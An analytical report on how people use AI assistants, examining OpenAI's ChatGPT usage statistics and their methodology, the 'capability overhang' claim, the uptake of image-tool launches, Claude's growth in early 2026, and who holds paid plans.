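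Experiments that require everyone to use a chatbot can't show when people would choose to use one. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes experiments in which participants chose whether to use AI for tasks as simple as naming an Olympic medallist. Participants used AI more often than a separate group's stated preferences had predicted, and people overestimated how much it helps with such tasks. Surveys that rely on people's own accounts may therefore miss some of the most trivial uses.

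Laboratory experiments also can't establish how often a problem arises in daily life. Chang's participants changed one in ten of their right answers to wrong ones after consulting a chatbot, but they were working through a list of exam questions. Ipsos found that most everyday use is brief, and someone who wants a recipe and a more polite email may go weeks without asking a question that has a single right answer.

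## Company records of what people do with ChatGPT

OpenAI's records of ChatGPT messages cover what people ask when they choose their own questions, whereas in an experiment researchers choose the questions. The company published a study of these records with the Harvard economist David Deming in September 2025, and in February 2026 it began releasing regular updates called Signals. Outsiders can download the statistics but not the messages, so the value of the figures depends on how OpenAI selects and sorts the messages.

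### How OpenAI turns messages into statistics

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes how the company produced the first Signals figures, which cover July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations a month. A language model removed names and other identifying details, and the company separated the text from the user's account. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then assigned each message to a category. It could read up to ten earlier messages in the conversation, because a request like "make it shorter" can't be categorized without them.

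No researcher read the messages. OpenAI also added small random errors to the published totals so that nobody could work out what a particular person had written. These errors have little effect on worldwide shares but matter more for small groups.

The sample excludes deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who say they are under 18, and anyone who has opted out of having their messages used for training. The last group is probably small, since most of the regular users Zhang and colleagues interviewed had never heard of the setting. Excluding teenagers probably matters more, because it removes many conversations about homework.

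Software makes mistakes when it sorts messages, so OpenAI checked its labels against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. But WildChat users are unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Bing Copilot ones, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5% respectively. Software that sorts WildChat well may therefore do worse on ordinary users' requests.

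*ShareChat* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many errors to expect. Its researchers had a small Llama model sort messages into 24 topics, and it matched their agreed labels 82% of the time. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, should do better, but some messages have no clear right answer, and the two researchers who labelled messages by hand sometimes disagreed.

OpenAI's categories are also very broad. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that "seeking information" covers anything from medical symptoms to celebrity trivia. The study also used OpenAI's categories, then grouped similar conversations into 36 to 53 narrower topics per country.

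Most of the published percentages are shares of messages, while surveys count people. Suppose ten people each have one conversation with ChatGPT. Nine of them send two messages each about recipes, and the tenth sends 22 about a computer program. Programming makes up 55% of the messages, although only one person in ten did any. If OpenAI picked one message from each conversation, programming would make up 10%. The 2025 study used roughly that second method, while Signals samples messages directly, so a small difference between their results may not mean that people changed what they do.

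### What the records leave out

The records leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and accounts that employers manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its figures therefore probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the text that Codex and ChatGPT together generated for enterprise customers. An agent writes far more per request than a chatbot does, so Codex's share of requests was presumably much lower.

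OpenAI studies business accounts separately. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to information about workers' roles. Its sample of workers six months after adoption covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. Early-career employees in this sample sent 13 more messages a week than executives, although many surveys have found that leaders use AI more. Executives may overstate their use in surveys, or use AI in ways that ChatGPT Enterprise doesn't record.

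OpenAI's data also don't cover other companies' assistants. If a programmer writes code with Claude and plans dinner with ChatGPT, OpenAI's records include only the dinner planning. People use other assistants differently. In the conversations collected for *ShareChat*, 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, were requests for information. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which uses Microsoft's records, describes people using Microsoft 365 Copilot as an everyday assistant across many kinds of office work, whereas most messages on personal ChatGPT accounts are unrelated to work. Employers provide Copilot, so this contrast mostly reflects where people use each product.

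### Information, advice and writing

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80% of conversations fell into three broad categories: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Practical guidance is advice fitted to the person, such as an exercise plan or help with a maths problem. Seeking information is closer to an ordinary web search. In more than half of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text they had supplied.

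About one message in ten involved tutoring or teaching, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of the study. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. The share of people who occasionally use ChatGPT for these purposes may be much higher. YouGov found that 14% of Americans had used AI for companionship, which doesn't contradict the 1.9% because someone who tried it once would count fully in the survey but hardly at all in the message records.

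Practical guidance, writing and information were still the most common uses of ChatGPT in OpenAI's figures for the second quarter of 2026, though requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

Personal use has grown faster than work use. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. During that year, work messages more than tripled while personal messages grew eightfold. Existing users accounted for most of the shift, which suggests that people often find personal uses for ChatGPT after they have used it for a while. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and personal use continued to follow past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

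OpenAI published the share of messages that were about work, and the press sometimes mistakes a fall in that share for a fall in the number. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* described "a steady decline in the amount of work-related messaging" from July 2024 to December 2025, but the number of work messages was rising for at least the first year of that period. Some work has also left the consumer records because, when a company buys ChatGPT Enterprise, its employees' messages are no longer counted there, even if they use ChatGPT exactly as before.

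The study's software classified messages as work or non-work from their text alone, without information about users' jobs. Dana, the nurse, is working when she asks for plainer wording for a leaflet, but a volunteer running a church fête could send the same request. The 70% is therefore an estimate and could be several percentage points too high or too low.

OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants from the reply:

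- Asking means seeking information or advice, as in "Is it safe to refreeze mince?"
- Doing means having ChatGPT produce something, such as a shorter version of a letter.
- Expressing means stating a feeling or opinion without wanting either, as in "I'm so glad this week is over."

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages in the 2025 study were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing". Asking was growing as a share of use. Among work messages, 56% were "doing".

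In August 2026, OpenAI announced a move "from asking to doing". Its evidence was that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. This compares work and non-work use in the same period, so it can't establish that people in general have moved from asking to doing.

If about 30% of messages in 2025 were for work and 56% of those were doing, then about 33% of personal messages must have been doing to give 40% overall. Doing was therefore roughly 1.7 times as common at work as in personal use in 2025, and is now more than twice as common. This difference has apparently widened, though the change in sampling could explain part of it. Asking is still the largest category outside work, so most people's personal use still fits the idea of ChatGPT as something that answers questions, even as OpenAI presents it as something that carries out tasks.

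### Trying more kinds of task

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The figures come from one in every thousand accounts opened between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026. OpenAI followed these accounts until the end of May, so the six-month figures can cover only those opened by about the end of November.

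For the first finding, OpenAI compared the messages each person had sent in the latest 28 days with those in their first 28 days. For the second, software sorted messages into 53 kinds of task, and OpenAI counted every kind each person had ever tried, so the count could never fall. Someone who uses ChatGPT for emails in the first month, plans a holiday with it in March and gets help with a tax form in April has a count of three, even if they use it only for emails in May.

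Sorting errors also raise the total. A person who sends 600 messages, all about recipes, has tried one kind of task. If the software mislabels 1% of them, six messages go into the wrong categories, and the person could appear to have tried as many as seven kinds.

People who stop using ChatGPT could also affect the result. OpenAI excluded users who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but its notes contain nothing about those who stopped later. If the six-month figures cover only people who were still active, the 50% applies only to those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

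Some widening in use is probably real, because researchers outside OpenAI also found it in other data. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) raised more varied topics over time, including more sensitive ones. Programming's share of conversations was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, an earlier model, while health's share was 33% higher. The newer model may have encouraged people to ask about their health, but by then they had also had longer to get used to ChatGPT.

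Doubling is also less impressive if people start with only a few kinds of task. OpenAI published the increase but not the starting number, so the typical user may have gone from three kinds of task to six, or from 10 to 20. Either way, the user would still not have tried most of the 53.

### The capability overhang

In January 2026, OpenAI published *Ending the Capability Overhang*. The capability overhang is the difference between what AI tools can do and what the typical user does with them. OpenAI tried to measure it mainly by counting reasoning tokens, the words and pieces of words that a reasoning model produces in its intermediate steps. Harder questions usually need more of them. OpenAI calls this measure "thinking capabilities" and uses it to gauge how deeply people use ChatGPT.

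The comparison covers only Plus subscribers, who all had automatic access to reasoning models. OpenAI calls the subscriber with the median monthly use of reasoning tokens the typical user. It calls the subscriber at the 95th percentile, who used more of these tokens than 95% of subscribers, a power user. The power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user, and almost three times as many per message.

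Dividing seven by three suggests that the power user sent a little over twice as many messages. This is approximate, because the person at the 95th percentile for the monthly total may not be at the 95th percentile for each message. Still, longer reasoning seems to account for at least as much of the gap as more frequent use.

Two invented subscribers illustrate the ratio. Maya, the median user, sends 30 messages in a month, and the model uses an average of 1,000 reasoning tokens on each, for a total of 30,000. Leo, at the 95th percentile, sends 70 messages that take 3,000 tokens each, for a total of 210,000, or seven times Maya's.

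The ratio doesn't show who gets more out of the subscription. A single answer about a letter from her landlord might save Maya a month's rent. Leo might spend most of his tokens on chess puzzles, or on a badly worded question that he has to ask five times. The model may also reason at length because a task is unclear, and the product's settings affect how long it reasons.

The ratio also doesn't measure how far Maya or Leo is from using everything ChatGPT can do. If they both doubled their use, it would still be seven. It would also stay at seven if a new model solved every problem with half the tokens, or if OpenAI released a new feature that neither of them used. OpenAI concedes that its measure is imperfect because it doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do. The experiment by Chang and colleagues came closer to measuring the overhang as OpenAI defines it, because it compared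 what a model could do alone with what people got from it on the same questions.

The ratio does show that people who pay the same price use ChatGPT very unequally, but a sevenfold difference is not unusual in itself. A person who takes the train every day makes seven times as many journeys as someone who takes it once a week, and the second person may live nearer to work.

OpenAI also reported that its average employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, and more than five times as many per message. These figures exclude employees' use of Codex, so their total use was higher. If "average" means the mean, a few very heavy users could have raised it well above the median employee's use. People who build and test AI also have far more reason than most people to give it hard problems.

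### Who counts as typical

The "typical user" in these comparisons pays $20 a month. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) compares the "typical power user" with the "typical user" without mentioning this. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments. Readers could easily take the sevenfold gap in his post to cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, although more than nine in ten users are on free plans or have never subscribed to Plus.

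The gap across all users is probably wider. Free users had less access to reasoning models at the time, and people who pay for a product are usually more interested in it. OpenAI considers its estimate conservative because, at the high end, the comparison leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and people who use its models through other software.

ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. But the $20 monthly subscription takes a larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so the Pakistanis who pay for it may be unusually committed users. Their high average is therefore weak evidence of how other Pakistanis use ChatGPT.

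The simplest uses vary least between countries. The leading country sent more than three times as many coding messages per person as a typical one, but for information and creative media the lead was only 46%. Subscribers' use of voice, image-making and search also varied much less between countries than their use of data analysis or agents. Features that people can use without changing how they work seem to spread more evenly.

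### Tools that employees have never tried

The most concrete figures on unused features come from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). They cover employees with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts who had used ChatGPT at least once in the past month or day:

| Never used | Monthly users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 19% | 3% |
| Reasoning | 14% | 1% |
| Search | 12% | 1% |

When OpenAI repeated these figures in January as evidence of the overhang, it gave only those for monthly users. The figures for daily users make the problem look much smaller, at least among regular users. Even among monthly users, 81% had tried data analysis at least once, though trying it once is little evidence of whether they found it worthwhile.

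Daily use doesn't necessarily lead people to discover the tools. Someone who works with spreadsheets has reason both to open ChatGPT every day and to try data analysis, while a colleague who opens it once a month to polish an email has no reason to do either. People who have used ChatGPT for longer have also had more chances to come across each feature.

The German technology news site heise online objected, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, that the 19% may have jobs with no data to analyse. This is a fair criticism of treating every unused tool as a missed opportunity. It applies less to search, since almost any office worker sometimes needs a current fact. But only 12% had never used search, and some of them may have had little need for it in ChatGPT because they already had a search engine open.

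These employees also don't represent the public well, because their companies pay for the accounts and often provide training. Among American adults who told Ipsos in March 2026 that they had used AI in the past week, 48% said they had ever had it search the web, compared with the 88% of Enterprise users who had used search. Part of the difference arises because usage records include searches that people don't remember or never noticed.

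### Does deeper use make people more productive?

OpenAI argues that closing the overhang would make people and countries more productive. Its main evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, which it matched with records of their use. Workers who said ChatGPT saved them more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits as those who said it saved them no time. Credit use rises with the use of advanced features. People who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four.

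The workers estimated their own savings, and people are not very good at this. More importantly, the comparison doesn't establish that using more features saves time. A data analyst may use ChatGPT more and save more time because dozens of their tasks suit it. A receptionist may have only two such tasks, and having more features would not change that. Heise online makes the same objection to the national figures and adds that OpenAI can't see how much people in each country use other companies' models.

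Heise also points out that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use. The benefit is somewhat indirect, because a Plus subscriber pays the same $20 however many tokens they use, and each token costs OpenAI money to produce. The company gains if deeper use persuades people to keep their subscriptions or choose a more expensive plan, or if governments buy its services. It released the overhang figures alongside an expansion of its programme for governments, so its choice of measure and headline is worth checking, though the underlying counts could still be accurate.

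OpenAI has since applied a similar measure to companies. In January 2026, the 10% of enterprise customers with the heaviest use generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as firms in the middle, and by June, 8.3 times as many. OpenAI ranks the firms afresh each month, so the companies in the top group may have changed. Agents, which produce a lot of text, also spread during those months, so the gap in tokens could widen quickly even if the gap in the value of the work did not. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable while a long one may add little.

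### Why most people use ChatGPT lightly

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans says he thinks the term "overhang" lets OpenAI avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that it doesn't yet meet a need strong enough for most people to make it a habit. A better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week. They may be stuck in front of an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong kind of product for what they need.

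Evans's main evidence is that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day, which he worked out from figures OpenAI released in a year-end promotion. The figure doesn't support his further suggestion that these people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. Someone who sends two messages every day sends only 730 a year. At six messages per conversation, the average among the students whose histories Ammari and colleagues studied, 1,000 messages would make about three conversations a week. Many of the 80% also joined during the year, so they had less time to reach 1,000.

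Surveys confirm that light use is still common, and using AI weekly doesn't mean relying on it. But regular use has grown since Evans wrote. In Epoch AI's polls, near-daily use among American adults more than doubled between March and August 2026. The new ChatGPT users OpenAI followed were also sending more messages after six months. People would be more likely to lose interest in a product with no clear everyday purpose, so these increases suggest that AI assistants have one, unless the figures leave out people who quit.

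OpenAI and Evans agree that most people use only a small part of what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI mostly attributes this to a lack of access and skills, and proposes training, certificates and agreements with governments. Evans expects the solution to be new products built for particular purposes, quite possibly by other companies. A third possibility is that many people want a machine's help with only a few tasks, and already use ChatGPT for those.

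Usage records don't show which of these explanations is right. A plumber who has never noticed the data analysis tool, one who tried to use it but couldn't find it, and one who has no data to analyse all appear as accounts with no use of it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the plumbers, or offer some of them training and others a simpler product and compare what they do a few months later.

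## Image tools and which launches people notice

Image tools are a good test of the claim that ordinary people miss new releases. OpenAI and Google released three much-discussed image tools between March 2025 and April 2026, and firms that track apps estimated how downloads and use changed after each release. A before-and-after comparison can show a sudden jump, but it can't rule out other causes in the same week. It also misses people who heard about a tool but didn't download or use it.

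### Cartoon portraits, March 2025

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on March 25, 2025. Within days people were posting large numbers of pictures on social media in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *My Neighbor Totoro*. OpenAI had promised the generator to every plan, but Fortune (2025) reported that demand forced the company to hold back access for a while. On March 31, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour.

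ChatGPT's app set records for weekly downloads and weekly users in the week its image generator launched, according to *The AI Ghibli Effect Propels ChatGPT Usage and Revenue* (Pandey, 2025) from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps. Xataka On's *One Million New Users in One Hour* cites Sensor Tower's estimates that downloads rose only 11% from the week before and active users 5%. Pandey reports that downloads rose another 216% and weekly users 27% the following week, once free users had the generator. Together, these increases mean that about three and a half times as many people downloaded the app that week as in the week before the launch.

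Free access probably explains much of the jump, but the portraits had also had another week to circulate, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. ChatGPT was the most downloaded app in the world in March, with 46 million downloads, narrowly ahead of Instagram, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT beats Instagram, TikTok becoming most downloaded app globally in March* (2025).

People kept making images after the fashion faded. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia grew from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025 that AI Humanist's *More personal, less professional* compares to a shark's fin. Total messages grew nearly sixfold over roughly the same year, so the number involving multimedia rose about twentyfold.

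### Figurines, August 2025

Google added an image editor to Gemini on August 26, 2025. By September 9, the app had gained 23 million new users, and people had edited more than 500 million images, according to 9to5Google's *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app*. Gemini then overtook ChatGPT at the top of the iPhone charts in Britain and the United States, as The Independent's *Google Gemini overtakes ChatGPT to top app charts* (2025) reported.

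App charts mainly reflect recent downloads, so ChatGPT could lose first place and still have far more users. Gemini already had nearly 450 million monthly users in July, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini overtakes ChatGPT for the first time* (2025), so the 500 million images average only a little over one per user. Enthusiasts presumably made dozens, which means many users made none.

In Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, the Google executive Josh Woodward traced a craze for turning oneself into a 3D figurine to an influencer in Thailand, after which it spread to Vietnam and Indonesia. Woodward said that many new users went on to use Gemini for other tasks, and that the app gained more women and more users aged 18 to 34.

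Gemini had 650 million monthly users by then, 200 million more than in July. The 23 million who joined in the editor's first two weeks equal only about 12% of that increase. More people no doubt came for the editor later, but the totals don't show how many.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026

OpenAI released its next major image model on April 21, 2026. The company tried to appeal to professionals by promising accurate charts and scientific diagrams, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026). Many people used it for avatars and fantasy portraits instead. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a hit in India* reported that India had the most users of the new model. In the launch week, people downloaded ChatGPT about 5 million times in India and 2 million in the United States, according to *ChatGPT Images 2.0 sees strong adoption in India,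 mixed results globally* (2026).

The release brought in few new users worldwide. The table gives Sensor Tower's estimates of the week-over-week change for each of OpenAI's two launches, though the April 2026 figure for active users may come from another firm, Similarweb.

| Week | Downloads | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| Generator launches, March 2025 | +11% | +5% |
| Free users have access, a week later | +216% | +27% (weekly) |
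| Images 2.0 launches, April 2026 | +11% | About +1% (daily) |

Yet OpenAI reported that image use rose by more than 50% in the weeks after the release, according to LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%*. Both findings can be true, because people who already used ChatGPT every day could make more images without changing the number of daily users. Download figures therefore don't reliably show whether existing users noticed an improvement.

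In August, OpenAI announced that multimedia had reached 7.8% of messages since the release of Images 2.0, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. This category covers analysing and retrieving media as well as generating them, so it may include a request to identify a mushroom in a photo. The share of messages that request a new image is therefore lower than 7.8%.

The 7.8% is also only slightly above the share a year earlier, just over 7%. OpenAI changed how it samples messages between the two measurements, so the difference may mean nothing. The company says multimedia use has risen steadily since the start of 2026, so the new model can't have caused all of the increase. The share may have fallen after the Ghibli trend and then recovered.

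By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, including images made through other companies' software. Even if all of them had been made in ChatGPT, the average would be roughly three per weekly user.

### How many people have made an image

Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 48% of chatbot users create or edit images or videos with a chatbot. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, that is 24% of all adults. In the Ipsos survey two weeks later, half of adults had used AI in the past week. Of those, 42% had generated an image at some point, which is 21% of all adults.

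| Survey | What people had done | Share of users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Create or edit images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Ipsos, March | Generated an image | 42% | At least 21% |
| Ipsos, March | Created or edited images | 44% | At least 22% |
| YouGov, April | Created or edited images | Not reported | 31% |

The remaining gap between Pew and Ipsos is easy to explain. Ipsos did not ask these questions of the half of adults who had used no AI that week. If one in twenty of them had ever created or edited an image with AI, the total would rise from 22% to 24.5%. Pew also included videos, and sampling error alone could account for a difference of two or three points.

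YouGov found a higher share partly because it asked about any AI tool, which could include a photo editor on a phone. It also surveyed volunteers and showed each only 15 of 23 tasks, so the margin of error for a single task is about five points. Younger people make more images. In a separate Pew survey, 38% of American teenagers had used chatbots to create or edit images or videos, according to *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a summary by the California School Boards Association (CSBA).

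All three adult surveys came before Images 2.0, and weekly use of AI has grown since. In May, SSRS found that 65% of adults used AI in a week. If 42% of those weekly users had made an image, the same share as before, that would be about 27% of adults. For half of adults to have made one, 77% of weekly users would have had to.

Image-making is spread more evenly across countries than most features, yet most adults have never tried it. If one person in five used a tool in every country, its use would be perfectly even but still limited to a minority. OpenAI found that image use varies relatively little between countries, but it looked only at people who pay for Plus.

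### Why a launch passes unnoticed

The published results from Pew, Ipsos, YouGov and SSRS cover products and tasks, but none gives the share of people who had heard of a particular launch. Pew found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, but a person can hear a lot about ChatGPT and nothing about Images 2.0. The evidence that launches go unnoticed is therefore indirect.

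Researchers could directly test which launches people notice by giving them a list of several recent launches and an invented one, and asking which they had heard of. The twice-monthly survey in SSRS's *Half of Americans Using AI Chat on Weekly Basis* (2026) could include this question soon after a release.

Infrequent use is the simplest explanation. A third of the past-week users in the Ipsos survey had used AI on only one day. If an assistant displayed a notice for three days, more than half of the people who use it one day a week would miss it. Many users also have little urge to explore. Only 36% of chatbot users told Pew they enjoy using one a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% said not too much or not at all.

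Many people also don't follow the channels that carry news of releases. In *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting*, Bill Pink of the polling firm Morning Consult reports that AI users are 30 percentage points more likely than the general public to use X, where AI companies post their announcements, and 31 points more likely to use Reddit. About two thirds of AI users call themselves the first to try new technology, compared with about a third of the public. These figures don't show where AI users heard about any release.

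People can easily miss an upgrade when the app looks the same. OpenAI says that its September image model, Images 2.5, produces sharper details and follows editing instructions more reliably. Someone who asks for a birthday card may get a better one and think they worded the request well. But an upgrade to a familiar app can still catch on if the results look different enough. The March 2025 image generator was also added to an app that people already had, and it became a worldwide trend.

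When a feature is announced before people can use it, some may try it too early and not return. In March 2025 the delay was short, and the trend was still growing when free users got the image generator. People who read about ChatGPT's Health feature had to wait 28 weeks, and many had presumably forgotten it by then. Limits on free use may have a similar effect. Free users got only two or three images a day with Images 2.0, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Visual Reasoning*, so a few failed attempts could use up their allowance.

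Of the possible explanations for why people miss launches, confusing names have the weakest evidence. Google's image editor was officially called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but it became famous under its nickname, Nano Banana. That suggests a memorable name can help, though nobody knows how the editor would have done without one.

The clearest confusion is about subscriptions. Ipsos asked 165 people with access to a paid ChatGPT plan which version they had, and 30% weren't sure. Another 25% said Pro, not far below the 33% who said Plus. Pro costs several times as much, so some of those who said Pro had probably mixed up the two plans. People who don't know which plan they have can't tell whether an announcement for Pro subscribers applies to them.

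Many people don't want to make pictures with AI. In YouGov's survey, 37% of adults had not done so and would not consider it, while 26% had not but would consider it. People in the first group may know all about image generators and not want one. Some may object on principle, but the answers don't include reasons. A launch could plausibly win over the second group, which is almost as large as the group who have already made an image.

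Lack of interest is therefore the best supported of these explanations for why people don't use image tools, but we can't tell from it whether they had heard of the tools. Limited access is also well supported, because use rose sharply when free users got the generator in 2025.

### Why pictures spread

A shared picture advertises the tool that made it. Someone who sees a friend's dog as a cartoon character immediately knows what the tool does and what to ask for. They can make their own in a minute and post it for their own friends to see. Tom's Guide's *Gemini is now #1 in the App Store* (2025) attributes Nano Banana's success partly to people not needing any skill in writing prompts. A tenant who gets a better answer about a tenancy agreement is unlikely to post it, so few other people see the improvement.

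Small differences in how readily people copy each other can decide whether a fashion takes off. If 1,000 people post a portrait and each inspires an average of 1.2 others to do the same, about 6,200 people will be posting portraits after ten rounds. If each inspires only 0.8 others, the number falls to about 107. Anything that makes copying slightly harder, such as a waitlist or a fee, could make a fashion shrink instead of grow.

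Xataka On argues that memes reach people whom technical advances do not, and the 2025 launches fit that view. However, people can enjoy a Ghibli portrait without knowing which company's tool made it. They also learn only one use from a meme, so someone who has turned a pet dog into a cartoon may not realise that the same tool can make a party invitation. Images 2.0 also produced shareable pictures, but ChatGPT could already make portraits, so better ones were less novel.

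### Claude's rise in spring 2026

Claude gained users in early 2026 without a popular trend for making images with it. Between February and May, while awareness of Claude doubled, its weekly use among American adults rose from 4% to 9%, according to PPC Land's report on the SSRS surveys. Overall AI use also grew, but at that rate Claude's weekly use would have reached only about 5%.

Anthropic ran its first Super Bowl advertisements on February 8. They mocked ChatGPT for putting ads in its replies and promised that Claude never would. Around the same time, the company released a new model, Opus 4.6, and was in a dispute with the Department of Defense because it refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous operations or mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic's Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) dates the first reports of this dispute to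 late January.

Downloads followed the advertising closely at first. According to Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026), people downloaded Claude about 63,000 times a day in mid-January and 116,000 times a day once Anthropic began teasing its Super Bowl ads. Downloads passed 170,000 on the day of the game and peaked at 225,000 on February 17. The late peak suggests that people were also hearing about Claude from friends or the news.

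Awareness of Claude also jumped early. SSRS ran its first survey on February 6–9 and its second on February 20–23, and PPC Land reports that awareness rose 58% between early and mid-February. From 21%, that would take it to about 33%, so more than half of the rise to May's 42% had happened within two weeks. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on February 27, after both surveys, so the ads are the likelier cause of the early jump, though the dispute was already in the news.

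Buying an ad did not by itself guarantee a large rise in use. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, relays figures from the bank BNP Paribas on three assistants whose makers advertised at the game. Daily users rose 11% for Claude, 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini. Claude had fewer users to begin with, though, so ChatGPT's 2.7% was almost certainly more people than Claude's 11%.

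The day after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some social media users were urging people to drop ChatGPT over OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, so part of the surge was probably a protest.

These downloads did not immediately lead to widespread use. In a survey that Epoch AI and Ipsos began three days later, 3.0% of adults had used Claude in the past week. The figure was 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. This trend is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant after correcting for the ten services Epoch AI tracked. Epoch AI also warns that its survey can't tie the increase to any event.

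The case for features rests mainly on who started using Claude. Pink found that active use doubled in four months among people earning at least $100,000 (from 8.5% to 17.1%) and among people with postgraduate degrees (from 7.3% to 15.0%). Awareness rose most, by 22 points, among people aged 65 and over, but only about 3% of them used it. News and television apparently reached everyone, while the people who started using Claude tended to be those likely to have office work for it. They may also be the people who try any new product first.

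For every ten points of added awareness, Claude gained about three points in active use, while Grok and DeepSeek each gained about two. That difference is smaller than Pink suggests by contrasting Claude with the other two, which became better known without gaining many users.

Existing users may also have begun using Claude more heavily. The measurement firm Comscore counted 22 million desktop conversations with Claude in March 2026, up 1,858% from about 1.1 million in October 2025, according to TV Technology's *Comscore's New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude*. Conversations grew far more steeply than the number of users, though the two measures cover different periods. Claude's abilities probably explain some of this growth, since people don't keep returning to an assistant because of an advertisement.

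In *Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads* (Perez, 2026), TechCrunch credits both the commercials and Opus 4.6. The two came within days of each other, so no available figures separate their effects. Most likely, advertising and news persuaded people to try Claude, and those who found it useful stayed. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reports that the number of paying subscribers was still growing in early March, which suggests that at least some newcomers wanted more than a quick look.

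## The versions of the assistants that most people meet

Most people who use an assistant pay nothing, though some of those who tried Claude in early 2026 went on to pay for it. Which model answers a user depends largely on their plan and on whether they type or speak. Someone who says "I use ChatGPT" may mean a small, fast model in a free phone app, a stronger one that comes with a subscription, or an agent that works alone for an hour.

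### Who has a paid plan

In March 2026, Ipsos asked American adults whether they had access to a paid version of each assistant, and who paid for it.

| Assistant | Pay for it themselves | Employer or school pays | Used any version in the past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 4% | 3% | 31% |
| Google Gemini | 3% | 3% | 21% |
| Claude | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Grok | 1% | 1% | 5% |

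One person can have several subscriptions, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Across all the services on Ipsos's list, including the smaller ones, between 5% and about 16% of adults were paying for at least one assistant themselves, and between 10% and about 22% had one through an employer or school.

Copilot probably leads because Microsoft bundles it with Microsoft 365, office software that many employers buy anyway. More people had paid access to Copilot (15%) than had used any version of it that week (11%). Of those with paid access, 55% didn't know whether the subscription was monthly or annual, perhaps because someone else handles the bill.

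The smallest figures may be mostly error. About 1% of respondents reported a paid subscription to a service called Clarity AI, which fewer than 0.5% had used that week. Part of the 1% figures for Claude and Grok could also come from people who ticked the wrong box.

Many people use AI for work without a subscription from their employer. Among those who used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, half relied on a personal subscription or had no subscription, 33% used a service their employer provided, and 11% used both. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), which analyses the same survey, found that work use varies with the type of plan. Of employed users on free plans, 38% used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those with an employer's subscription. Employers may encourage work use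 by providing accounts, but people who already use AI heavily at work may also ask for them.

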